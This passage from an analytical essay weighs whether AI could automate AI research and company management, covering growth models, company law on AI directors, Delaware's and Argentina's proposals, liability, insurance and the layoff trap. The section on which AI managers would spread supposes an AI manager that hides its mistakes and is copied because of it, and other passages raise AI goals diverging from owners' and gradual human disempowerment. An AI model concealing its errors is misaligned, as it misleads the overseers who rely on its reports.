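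Chan and colleagues wrote a September 2026 paper on AI research with researchers from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They describe a loop in which better AI systems act as a larger research workforce, which produces still better systems. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million such researchers, if the AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

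Their model starts from an equation that economists use for innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ.

The number λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

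dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β).

This is the same as the equation for M, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so p would be 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

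The estimates of r are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values includes numbers below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period, so Ho and Whitfill may have credited better software with gains that came from that increase. But most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

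The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They think full automation within a few years is a serious possibility.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of software quality hides the difference between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work AI gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. Such a measure implies that enough first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

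An explosion needs AI to become more efficient and capable of more tasks, both fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. A parcel company whose software wrote perfect rotas in a second would still have to wait for a person to load each van. If AI only becomes capable of more tasks, a fixed supply of computers has to cover more and more work.

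Capability seems to be growing easily fast enough, but efficiency is borderline. Tadepalli estimates that AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers at leading developers has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates gives an r of 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. In 200,000 simulations with different assumptions, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns that this isn't a probability. The figure depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of about ten. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

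Whether r is above 1 matters less than it sounds, because an r only slightly above 1 would look much like steady growth, though that growth would already be very fast. If r were 1.07 in Chan and colleagues' model and β stayed at 1.01, progress would still accelerate, but it would take about seven years to become ten times as fast. The software would first have to double in quality about 47 times, an improvement of more than a hundred trillion times, and progress would very probably hit some physical limit before then. With their own figures, the same speed-up takes between eight and nine doublings, or an improvement of a few hundred times.

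More AI researchers would also need more computers for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace computing. In their main model the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of computers need not stop an intelligence explosion. But they found that computing could remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs. Developers often extrapolate from smaller experiments, and nobody outside these companies has good data on how well that works.

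METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, lists several ways a speed-up could fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing (METR 2026). Its researchers found none of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much a better model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, a quantity close to p.

If research does accelerate, the leading developer could get further ahead even if its followers copy everything as promptly as before. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that freely available models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software a little under twice as good as its followers'. In their accelerating scenario, the same lead would make it about 18 times as good by the time progress was ten times as fast.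 For Hanson's leaks to keep the followers close behind, copying would have to speed up too. It might, since the followers would also have better AI to help them copy.

### Would a speed-up reach a parcel company?

Alder has to turn better software into profit before it can pay for research. Suppose it were rich enough to pay for its own AI research, with the favourable returns in Chan and colleagues' model, but had to manage itself four times as well to double its research budget. Then λ would count for half as much, and p would be 1 + 0.70 − 1.01, or 0.69. Growth at Alder would slow, even though the same discoveries would produce an explosion at the developer.

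Even that is probably too generous. Suppose $2 of the $8 Alder spends on each parcel comes from poor planning, and the other $6 pays for drivers, fuel, vans and depots that any plan would need. The first upgrade might halve the waste and save $1. The next would save 50 cents, then 25, then 12 or 13. However good the software becomes, profit can't rise above $3 a parcel at the old price of $9. After a few upgrades, the extra profit from the next one would hardly cover its subscription, and Alder might do better to spend the money on a new depot.

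A much better AI could change the business itself, perhaps by designing robots that load vans and carry parcels to the door. The $6 would then start to fall as well. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that if abundant machine intelligence spread through the economy, it could greatly speed up both the production of ordinary goods and invention outside AI. Hanson notes that a fully automated factory could make a copy of itself in a few months.

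But physical work gives slower feedback than software. An AI can change a program and test it within minutes, whereas Alder may need a winter to find out whether its robots can cope with ice. Chan and colleagues accept that even an AI that outdoes people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulation could hold it back. Even if Alder's system wrote a perfect application to let robots use the pavements, Alder would have to wait for the town council to discuss it at its next monthly meeting.

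Customers' trust also takes time to earn, however clever the manager is. These delays affect every company, so Birch could still fall behind. But the delays make it unlikely that Alder would gain an overwhelming lead in a few weeks, even if AI research were moving that fast.

Explosive progress could still bring both carriers a new competitor. UberTool planned to improve in private and then enter other industries. A developer with a large enough lead might do the same, keeping its best AI manager for itself and renting vans. It would need drivers, depots and permits like any other carrier, and it would probably earn more by selling the AI to every carrier in the country. But if it did deliver parcels, Alder would have no better defence than Birch, and Alder's subscriptions would have helped pay for the new competitor.

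## Could laws or restraint keep people in charge of companies?

Suppose Alder's directors want their AI system to replace them altogether. In most countries, company law is an obstacle. The singularity argument tends to leave out such obstacles because it rests on the assumption that any company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't. But the same law applies to both Alder and Birch, so neither falls behind the other by obeying it.

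### Who can be a director

Every director of a Delaware corporation must be a "natural person", meaning a human being. Delaware's rules matter far beyond the state because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, as Quinn (2026) notes in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. California and Germany also require human directors, according to Möslein's 2017 survey.

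Britain requires a company to have only one human director. This prevents an AI from taking sole control, but in principle two other companies could serve as directors, follow their software's advice and outvote the human. Parliament passed a law in 2015 to stop companies from serving as directors, though it had not taken effect when Möslein wrote. Liechtenstein already lets legal entities sit on boards.

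These rules reflect company law's requirement that directors act in good faith, which a court can judge only by asking what somebody knew and intended. In *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, Jain describes India's Companies Act as a system for finding a human being's state of mind and holding that person accountable for it.

The rules are looser for chief executives and other officers than for directors. Delaware and California do not specify that officers must be human. Möslein concludes that a legal entity could hold such a post there, and that an AI could too if it qualified as one.

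### What the directors may hand over

Directors can't do everything themselves, so the law lets them delegate. Britain's standard company rules allow them to delegate to a "person or committee", which, read literally, excludes machines. Möslein thinks the rule's purpose, efficient management, supports a broader reading.

The law limits what directors can delegate in two ways. First, they must keep the core of management. Most countries define this core vaguely, but Swiss law is clearer and requires the board to set the company's strategic goals, decide the means of reaching them, and check progress. Second, directors must supervise whatever they delegate. An English court confirmed this in a case about Barings, the bank that collapsed in 1995 after one trader's hidden losses. Möslein infers that directors who use AI need not understand every line of code, but must understand the guidelines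 it follows and make sure its decisions are lawful.

Alder's board may therefore let an AI set prices and plan rotas, but not choose the company's goals unsupervised. In these countries, it is already broadly legal for machines to manage within set limits, but mostly not for them to run an ordinary corporation entirely.

Company law could even push boards towards AI, because directors have to inform themselves before they decide. In the American case *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, the court found directors in breach of their duty because they had prepared badly, whatever the merits of their decision. Möslein thought it would be hard to fault a board for not using AI while such systems were rare and expensive, but expected that to change as they spread. Birch's directors might one day have to explain in court why they had not consulted an AI system, though they would still be free to reject its advice.

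### Petrin's fused board

The legal scholar Martin Petrin expects the board to disappear. In *The Impact of AI and New Technologies on Corporate Governance and Regulation*, Petrin (2024) separates administrative work, such as scheduling and reporting, from work that needs judgement. He estimates from consultancies' surveys that administration takes up more than half of managers' time and judgement about 72 per cent of directors' time. He leans towards the view that AI will eventually do both kinds of work.

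A single AI system would then replace the directors, forming what Petrin calls a "fused board", and would also take over from the managers below them, creating "fused management". Boards exist largely to stop managers from serving themselves, and Petrin thinks a properly programmed AI would have no private interests to serve. Shareholders might still choose the system and switch to another. He accepts that today's rules on human directors are largely incompatible with this arrangement, but presumes that lawmakers will remove them.

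The argument is weakest in assuming that the AI is "properly programmed". If Alder's AI pursues a goal slightly different from its owners', a fused board removes the people who might have noticed. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper at least had a separate boss, though the two shared the same blind spots, whereas fused management would make them a single system.

Petrin also expects the law on managers' liability to change, and suggests in *Corporate Management in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that it may come to resemble product liability, with companies and shareholders suing the developer of a faulty AI manager. Armour and Eidenmüller would instead make the company that uses the AI responsible to the people it harms, because that company chooses the system, decides where to use it, and can usually prevent failures at the lowest cost. The two approaches could work together. For example, an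 injured pedestrian could sue Alder, which could then sue the developer if their contract allows it.

### The self-driving taxi company

Armour and Eidenmüller expect self-driving subsidiaries to come first. Their example is a taxi firm that puts each self-driving taxi in a separate company. Software drives the taxi, takes the bookings and sends the bills, so that company has little need for human managers.

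The arrangement also limits what the parent can lose. Suppose a taxi causes $5 million in injuries, and the company that owns it has no assets except the car, worth $40,000. The parent, as shareholder, normally loses only what it invested, so the victims may collect very little. Companies run by people can use the same structure, but their managers may be personally liable, which gives them a reason to be careful. The taxi company has no such managers. Courts can sometimes make shareholders pay when they abuse the corporate form, but an ordinary software failure may not count as abuse.

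Armour and Eidenmüller expect that, in the longer run, competition will force companies to operate without human decision-makers wherever the law permits it. Their prediction is close to the selection step, but with an explicit legal condition.

### Can a company exist without any people?

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that American law might already allow software to run a company. In his method, a founder sets up a limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible type of business that needs no board and whose owners are called members. The founder adopts an agreement that commits the LLC to follow a piece of software, gives the LLC some money, and then resigns as its only member. If the LLC survives without members, it can own property and sign contracts, and the software controls what it does.

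Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, examined several jurisdictions and also found that algorithmic companies were possible under existing law, according to *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites his warning that such companies could put algorithms beyond the effective reach of regulators.

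An LLC normally has to close if it goes without members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern's route to a machine-run LLC works only where the founder can opt out of that rule, and a judge might refuse to let an agreement defeat the rule's purpose. Courts have rarely had to decide the question. The company would also need a bank account, and banks commonly ask who controls a business. Still, the rules for corporate directors are not a reliable way to keep people in charge of every kind of company.

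### Delaware's draft and Argentina's bill

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" (AIC) whose legal manager is an AI agent. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced it in the legislature as of 19 November.

Each AIC would have exactly one owner and could not own another AIC, which would rule out the simplest chains of machine-run companies. A committee of officials and outside experts would decide which AICs to admit to a supervised trial, and the whole programme would end after 30 months. Officials could shut down an AIC if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was breaking the law or harming the public. The AI would have to document its every action.

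Because an AI manager has no obvious state of mind, one clause would have courts presume that it knew any fact it could derive from its training and abilities, and that it intended any consequence a sensible person would have foreseen. If Alder were an AIC and its system sent vans into a storm, the system's lawyers could not simply argue that software intends nothing.

The owner would not normally pay for the AIC's mistakes if the company had enough capital at the time. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking, and letting the AIC do business outside its stated purpose. But the owner would have to keep topping up the capital, and creditors could enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty might make the owner pay for a large accident, since the claim would leave the company short of capital. A court would have to reconcile the two rules.

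In the trial, the owner would itself have to be a company or similar entity, so a second layer of limited liability might protect any human's savings from an injured customer's claims.

The trial could produce evidence that tests of AI managers have so far lacked, because real companies would run for up to two years under outside supervision. But the public might not see much of it. The records companies submit would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and the committee's final report may leave out the details needed to compare AI managers with human ones.

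Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez said a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, the main drafter said he didn't believe a company would do that. The draft excludes banking by name, but relies on the committee and existing regulators to refuse other risky businesses.

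Patibanda-Sanchez also defended the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, which she wrote with John Nay, whose company Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a ban would probably fail, and that AI-run businesses would move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Vinge made a similar claim about bans on automation in general. The argument is fairly convincing for a software company, which can serve Delaware's residents from anywhere. But a parcel company needs depots and vans in the towns it serves, so local officials can impose conditions on it no matter where it is registered.

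Argentina's government has sent its Congress a more radical bill, under which a company could have no human shareholders at all. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* that even the most autonomous type would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that a Senate committee took up the bill again in August. Later that month, after criticism, the government decided to change the bill, mainly the part on automated companies, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026).

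These proposals partly support Petrin's presumption that lawmakers will remove the obstacles. But neither had become law, and both left some responsibility with a person or a conventional company.

### The human who only signs

A law can require a company to have a human director without ensuring that the director makes its decisions. Alder's AI could choose the depots, set the budget and write the minutes, while a retired accountant signs every document it produces. The company would technically comply with the law, but the AI would be in charge. This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on a job title, because neither the owners, who want the AI's speed, nor the accountant, who wants the fee, would have a reason to report the arrangement.

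Signing carries some risk because a director who supervises nothing is in breach of duty. Suppose the signer faces a 2 per cent chance each year of having to pay $1 million in damages. Someone with $1 million to lose should ask for at least $20,000 a year to take that risk, while someone with only $10,000 to lose should ask for at least about $200. Companies looking for a cheap signature will therefore find people with little to lose, and unlimited liability like that of Argentina's promoter gives little protection if the promoter is poor. The threat of prison works on rich and poor alike, but a prosecutor usually has to prove more than carelessness.

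Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, two researchers who want tighter rules, propose that every company have at least one identifiable human with real control over it. According to Markovic's (2026) article on their study, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the person in control.

Regulators could look for signs that a director is really in control. A director who approves 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, for example, has about 14 seconds for each. Inspectors could also ask how often the director has refused something, and why. But reviewing decisions properly slows the company down, and speed is much of what Alder was paying for. A stricter test would therefore give companies more to gain by faking compliance.

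The objection is strongest if the aim is for people to make the decisions. A paid signer is more useful for accountability, because a court can question the signer, and a signer who fears prison may refuse to sign an obviously criminal order.

*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that if the law treated AI systems as persons, people could also hide behind them, using them as "synthetic fronts". An injured customer would have to sue a machine that owns nothing, while the people who profited from it kept their money. *Human Indignity* (2018) describes a company that creates a second company to break the law for it and then cease to exist.

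### Rules that work whoever signs

Liability, insurance, audits and licences can affect a company's behaviour even if its human director is a figurehead. Armour and Eidenmüller recommend strict liability, under which a company pays for damage its AI unlawfully causes even if nobody was careless. They would add compulsory insurance, because strict liability is useless against a company with no money.

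Suppose Alder's AI could save $500,000 a year by cutting drivers' rest breaks, which would add a 10 per cent yearly chance of a crash causing $8 million in damage. The expected damage is $800,000 a year, which is more than the saving. But if the vans belong to a subsidiary with assets of only $1 million, a crash can cost the subsidiary at most $1 million, or an average of $100,000 a year, so an AI that maximises profit will cut the breaks. If the subsidiary has to carry $8 million of insurance, and the insurer finds out about the change, the premium should rise by roughly $800,000 and the AI will keep the breaks.

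The insurer has to judge the risk, which is hard with a new kind of manager and few past accidents. It also needs enough money to pay the claims. If it covers a hundred carriers that all rent the same AI, one misread storm warning could bring a hundred claims on the same day. Insurers may therefore charge a lot at first, or refuse coverage, and either would slow the spread of machine management even without a ban.

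Delaware's draft relies more on minimum capital requirements. Armour and Eidenmüller consider these weak protection, since a company in trouble has often lost its capital by the time its victims sue. They also mention making shareholders liable for harm in proportion to their holdings, but doubt that victims could always trace the real owners through chains of foreign companies.

An audit would examine the AI before it causes harm. Armour and Eidenmüller suggest that the law could define a range of permitted goals and close any company whose AI pursues others. Möslein expects company law to rely more on checking a robot director's code in advance, since punishing it afterwards may have no effect. But he warns that giving this job to state agencies could endanger companies' freedom to run their own affairs. In 2017 he thought a robot director's future compliance would be easy to foresee from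 its code, but engineers can't predict a large language model's behaviour by reading the numbers inside it. Auditors of these models would have to rely heavily on tests and records of past decisions.

Markovic reports that since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI can't avoid a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

Companies that copy themselves are harder to control. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of AI-run companies registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the others file lawsuits, move its assets, and set up replacements. Fines have little effect, and there may be nobody to imprison. Hoel and Aguirre suggest a national register linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, and banking rules that would cut such companies off from the financial system. *How to Count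 AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form called the A-corp, which AI would run but people would own, so that victims could trace an AI's actions to particular owners.

Armour and Eidenmüller expect countries to compete for AI businesses by offering lax rules, at least at first. Delaware's interest in company registration fees makes that plausible. Rules for doing business in a place, such as mandatory insurance for every van on the road, are harder to escape than rules for registering a company there.

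These tools can stop a company from gaining an advantage by leaving strangers to pay for its mistakes, but none of them ensures that people stay in charge. If Alder's AI has fewer accidents than Birch's managers, Alder's insurance will cost less, and compulsory insurance will help the AI-run company win.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies might also hold back without a law, as two leading AI developers did in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its AI development in September, and in November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training a model.

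The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would change very little. That is plausible if the company's other research and its rivals' work continued during it.

In these cases, two companies in one of the world's most competitive industries held back some of their work, so competition does not make all restraint impossible. But a temporary pause is weak evidence that a company would accept a lasting one. Each company also had selfish reasons to be careful, since a serious accident could harm it far more than the delay.

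The pauses were also about building AI, not using it to manage companies. People made the decision to stop, and ran both companies before and afterwards. Whether a parcel carrier could refuse an AI manager depends on how fast it would lose customers. Suppose Alder and Birch start with equal sales, and only Alder has an AI manager. In the selection equation's fast case, where bD is 0.5 a year, waiting six weeks would cut Birch's share of their combined sales from 50 per cent to about 48.6, and waiting a year to about 38. If bD is 0.02, close to what Babina and colleagues' figures imply, waiting a year would cut Birch's share by only about half a percentage point.

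Restraint may be harder to organise among carriers than among AI developers. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and the public notices when one of them stops. A country may have hundreds of carriers, and none can easily tell whether another's pricing manager still makes the decisions. If they all agreed to keep human managers, they might also break competition law, which often forbids rivals to agree not to use a cheaper method. Alder and Birch could ask the legislature to impose the same rule on everyone, but enforcing it would require inspectors who could tell whether a manager was making the decisions or only signing them.

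## If the forecast is right, is that a reason to hurry?

Suppose the first four steps of the singularity argument hold: AI manages at least as well as people, the companies that use it win, customers and capital follow them, and their lead grows faster and faster. Whether to hurry still depends on whose interests we consider. Birch's owners want their company to survive. The country where Birch delivers parcels wants cheap deliveries, but it also needs customers with money to spend. Humanity has an interest in being able to correct its mistakes.

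For Birch, the advice is fairly sound. If growth accelerates, with p at 1.5 in the reinvestment equation, and Birch buys the same AI manager a year after Alder, Alder's management will be 21 per cent better than Birch's after ten years and four times as good after nineteen. If growth were steady, with p at 1, Alder would stay about 10 per cent ahead.

The same figures can be a reason to give up. A carrier that is already several years behind can't catch up by hurrying, so its owners may do better to sell the vans while they can still find a buyer. An investor who owns equal shares in both carriers, as many pension funds do with rival companies, may not mind which one wins. The advice is most useful to a company near the front, and matters more to Birch's managers than to shareholders who can sell.

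### The case for speed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) think that society should hurry. They wrote *The future of AI is already written* for Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They argue that full automation is both inevitable and desirable, so people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

Barnett and his co-founders draw their evidence for inevitability from the history of invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs, their civilisation had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. The founders conclude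 that a technology tends to appear soon after it becomes possible, no matter who is working on it.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have sometimes held a technology back. America nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, but coal and gas could do the same job. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and countries kept making them. The world has not cloned human beings, but cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. In their view, people may be able to delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but they cannot forgo it.

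That last concession matters because, if people can delay automation, anyone who wants it early has to give a reason. Barnett and colleagues point to the size of the benefits. They expect great material abundance, medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

About 60 million people die each year. If full automation eventually prevented one death in twenty, each year of delay would mean three million more deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen reasoned along these lines in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), calling deaths that AI could have prevented if nobody had held it back "a form of murder".

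The same arithmetic can favour delay. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-2,700 chance of killing everyone amounts to three million deaths on average. If an extra year of preparation reduced the risk of extinction by more than that, waiting would save more lives on average than hurrying, even without counting future generations. People who disagree about how fast to move often disagree about whether another year would reduce the risk.

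People who argue for speed also worry about who would lead if they slowed down, much as Vinge feared that a ban would merely hand an advantage to someone else. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives who feared losing control if they pressed ahead and falling behind if they didn't. Many wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone.

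Most of the promised benefits come from AI doing science, which doesn't require AI to run companies. For Alder and Birch, the benefit of machine management is mainly cheaper parcels. If an AI manager cuts the price of a delivery by $1, a year's delay costs customers $1 on each parcel sent that year. That saving is worth having, but it is a much weaker reason to take risks than a cure for cancer.

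### Ten carriers that share their customers

Companies can all end up worse off by following advice that would help any one of them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) studies what happens when the workers companies lay off are also their customers. Alex Imas had raised the same worry, that people without work have no money to buy what businesses make.

A simplified version has ten similar carriers. Each can save $10 million a year by replacing its workers with AI. The dismissed workers then spend less, which takes $30 million a year out of the industry's sales. The ten carriers share that loss evenly, so each loses $3 million.

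If Alder alone automates, it gains $7 million and the other nine lose $3 million each. If all ten automate, each saves $10 million and loses $30 million in sales, so each is $20 million worse off than before. The change in Birch's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, depends on what the others do:

| | Birch keeps its workers | Birch automates |
|---|---|---|
| No other carrier automates | 0 | +7 |
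| All nine others automate | −27 | −20 |

In both rows, Birch is $7 million better off automating. So in this model, its directors will automate even if they understand that the industry is ruining itself.

Having fewer competitors helps. With only two carriers, each would bear $15 million of the $30 million loss, more than the $10 million it saves by automating, so neither would automate. With more than three carriers, each bears less than $10 million, so all of them automate. Competition therefore makes the problem worse here, although economists usually expect it to protect customers.

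Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's full model has identical companies in a single industry, which decide once how much to automate. At first they assume that wages stay fixed and that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. The demand lost for each job that AI takes is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Here w is the worker's wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend in the industry, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover from new jobs or other support. If AI does the job at a cost of c, the company saves w − c. It automates when that saving is greater than ℓ/N, its share of the lost demand ℓ when there are N companies.

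The formula shows that the example with ten carriers is extreme. Dismissed workers can cut their spending by no more than they used to earn, so a loss of $30 million requires wages of at least $30 million. If AI saves only $10 million of that, it must cost at least two-thirds as much as the workers. Cheap AI avoids this worst case. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. For every $100 of wages, companies then save $70 and lose $35 in sales, so they could all automate and still be better off.

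Companies would still automate too much, because in the full model each job is harder to automate than the one before. With these figures, companies in a market with very many competitors automate twice as many jobs as would be most profitable for them as a group. The cost of automating the harder jobs and the loss of sales then cancel the entire gain, leaving profits the same as if nobody had automated and workers poorer.

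Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job, equal to the demand that other companies lose as a result. In the ten-carrier example, each carrier that automated would pay $27 million. Alder would save $10 million by automating, but it would lose $3 million in sales and owe the tax, so it would keep its workers.

Most other remedies do less in the model. A universal basic income would help people meet their living costs, but Birch would still gain $7 million by automating. A tax on profits would shrink that gain without removing it. Retraining helps to the extent that workers find well-paid jobs. An agreement among the carriers would probably collapse, since each could gain by secretly breaking it. But companies might avoid the automation tax too, by moving the work to a country that doesn't have one.

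The best objection is that new demand may replace the old. If the dismissed drivers find equally well-paid work, η is 1 and the problem disappears. If they find better-paid work, η is above 1, and companies automate too slowly because their rivals receive most of the extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that technology has often led to better jobs eventually, and that building data centres for AI is creating skilled work. They reply that dismissed workers have typically suffered large and lasting losses of income during these transitions.

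Owners also spend some of their profits, and customers who pay less for parcels can buy more of other things. In the extreme example, owners would have to spend three times what they saved to replace the lost sales, so their spending alone couldn't solve the problem. But because prices are lower, the fall in dollar sales overstates the fall in goods sold. The paper also acknowledges that AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale the trap requires. It shows how companies could harm themselves by hurrying, but not that this is happening now.

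The trap applies far more to fully automated firms than to machine management on its own. If Birch replaces only its pricing manager and its investment committee, a few well-paid people have less to spend, but if it also replaces every driver, sorter and clerk, whole towns have less to spend. A government could therefore welcome AI managers and still want to slow the automation of other jobs.

### Whom would the companies serve?

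An economy could avoid the layoff trap and still stop serving people. In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander continues the story of the battery company that has replaced its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company. Its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated companies, instead of into family cars. Once every company is like this, Alexander writes, the economy is "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless".

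Alexander himself gives good reasons for doubting this. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so each should ultimately serve a human customer, and its profits should eventually reach human shareholders. He can imagine an accidental loop in which one company sells mining robots for steel and another sells steel for mining robots, with no person wanting either. But nobody has a reason to pay for such a loop, and he doesn't know whether a whole economy could form one.

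He worries more about small distortions. Suppose a hundred companies stand between a mine and the people it serves, and each passes on 99 per cent of what the next one wants. Only about 37 per cent of the original purpose is left at the end. The calculation is crude, because customers complain and companies correct their mistakes. But if AI managers make decisions faster than customers can complain, more distortions will get through.

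Alexander also thought this future was unlikely, because he expected a superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario therefore applies to a world where AI takes over companies without a sudden explosion, and he thought that world might not be so bad for the first couple of years.

A reader named Graeme added that billions of human consumers have a lot of inertia, and that the economy can change only as fast as people put AI in charge of things. That is reassuring, but the delay Graeme was counting on would disappear if every company followed advice to hurry.

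Argentina's government has proposed companies without human owners. *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes an article in which President Javier Milei argued for them. He called limited liability a precondition for such companies, because AI that acts on its own judgement in unpredictable situations will sometimes cause harm.

An ownerless company could have an advantage because it pays no dividends. Suppose two companies each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One pays half of its profit to shareholders and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other keeps all its profit and grows by 10 per cent. After fifty years, the second company is about ten times as large as the first. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo worried about markets of this kind in a 2018 thought experiment, which he used to argue that neoliberal policies would make superintelligence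 more dangerous.

An ownerless company can exist only if somebody creates it and gives up the profits, and few investors want to do that. A company also can't earn 10 per cent for ever on capital that keeps growing, because it runs out of good projects. Legislators can refuse to recognise ownerless companies.

### Which AI managers would spread?

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to act on AI systems as well as on companies. In his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argued that AI systems meet all the conditions for natural selection, including replication, which Branwen thinks companies lack. He fears that if companies keep copying whichever systems compete best, the systems that spread will often be ones that deceive people or gain power over them.

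Suppose Alder tries out ten versions of its AI manager. Nine report all their mistakes, and the tenth hides some of its own. The tenth looks best in the quarterly figures, so Alder copies it to all sixty depots. Alder has selected a dishonest manager, though no one wanted one, because it judged the versions by figures that a manager can improve by hiding mistakes. This can happen even if the AI never planned to spread.

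But selection can also produce obedience. Farmers bred dogs and cattle for tameness, and companies will prefer AI managers that follow instructions and don't embarrass them in court. Whether selection makes AI managers safer depends on what the people choosing them can observe. If Alder audits all ten versions for a year before copying one, it is much more likely to notice the hidden mistakes. If it has to choose by Friday because Birch is about to buy, it will rely on the quarterly figures. Hendrycks's remedies include designing AI systems' goals carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and creating institutions that help competitors cooperate.

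### Losing influence a little at a time

People could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If machines can fill these roles better and more cheaply, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants.

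Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would find it harder to keep it in others. Voters might ask their government to protect human jobs, but the automated companies would have money to influence politicians and public opinion, and they could use any favourable laws to earn more. People might eventually be unable to regain their influence. Nobody would need to plan this, because anyone who refused to replace people would fall behind competitors who did.

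*Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique published in August 2026, points out that such scenarios assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalls while companies still need people, the process could stop partway.

Another reply is that people don't have to be economically useful to have power. Pensioners no longer work, but they vote and own property, and politicians are often afraid to offend them. Norway's government receives a lot of oil money and has remained democratic. However, Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and several other governments that rely on oil money have been much less responsive to their citizens. This suggests that people might keep their influence in an automated economy if they have time to secure it beforehand, by spreading ownership widely or protecting their votes.

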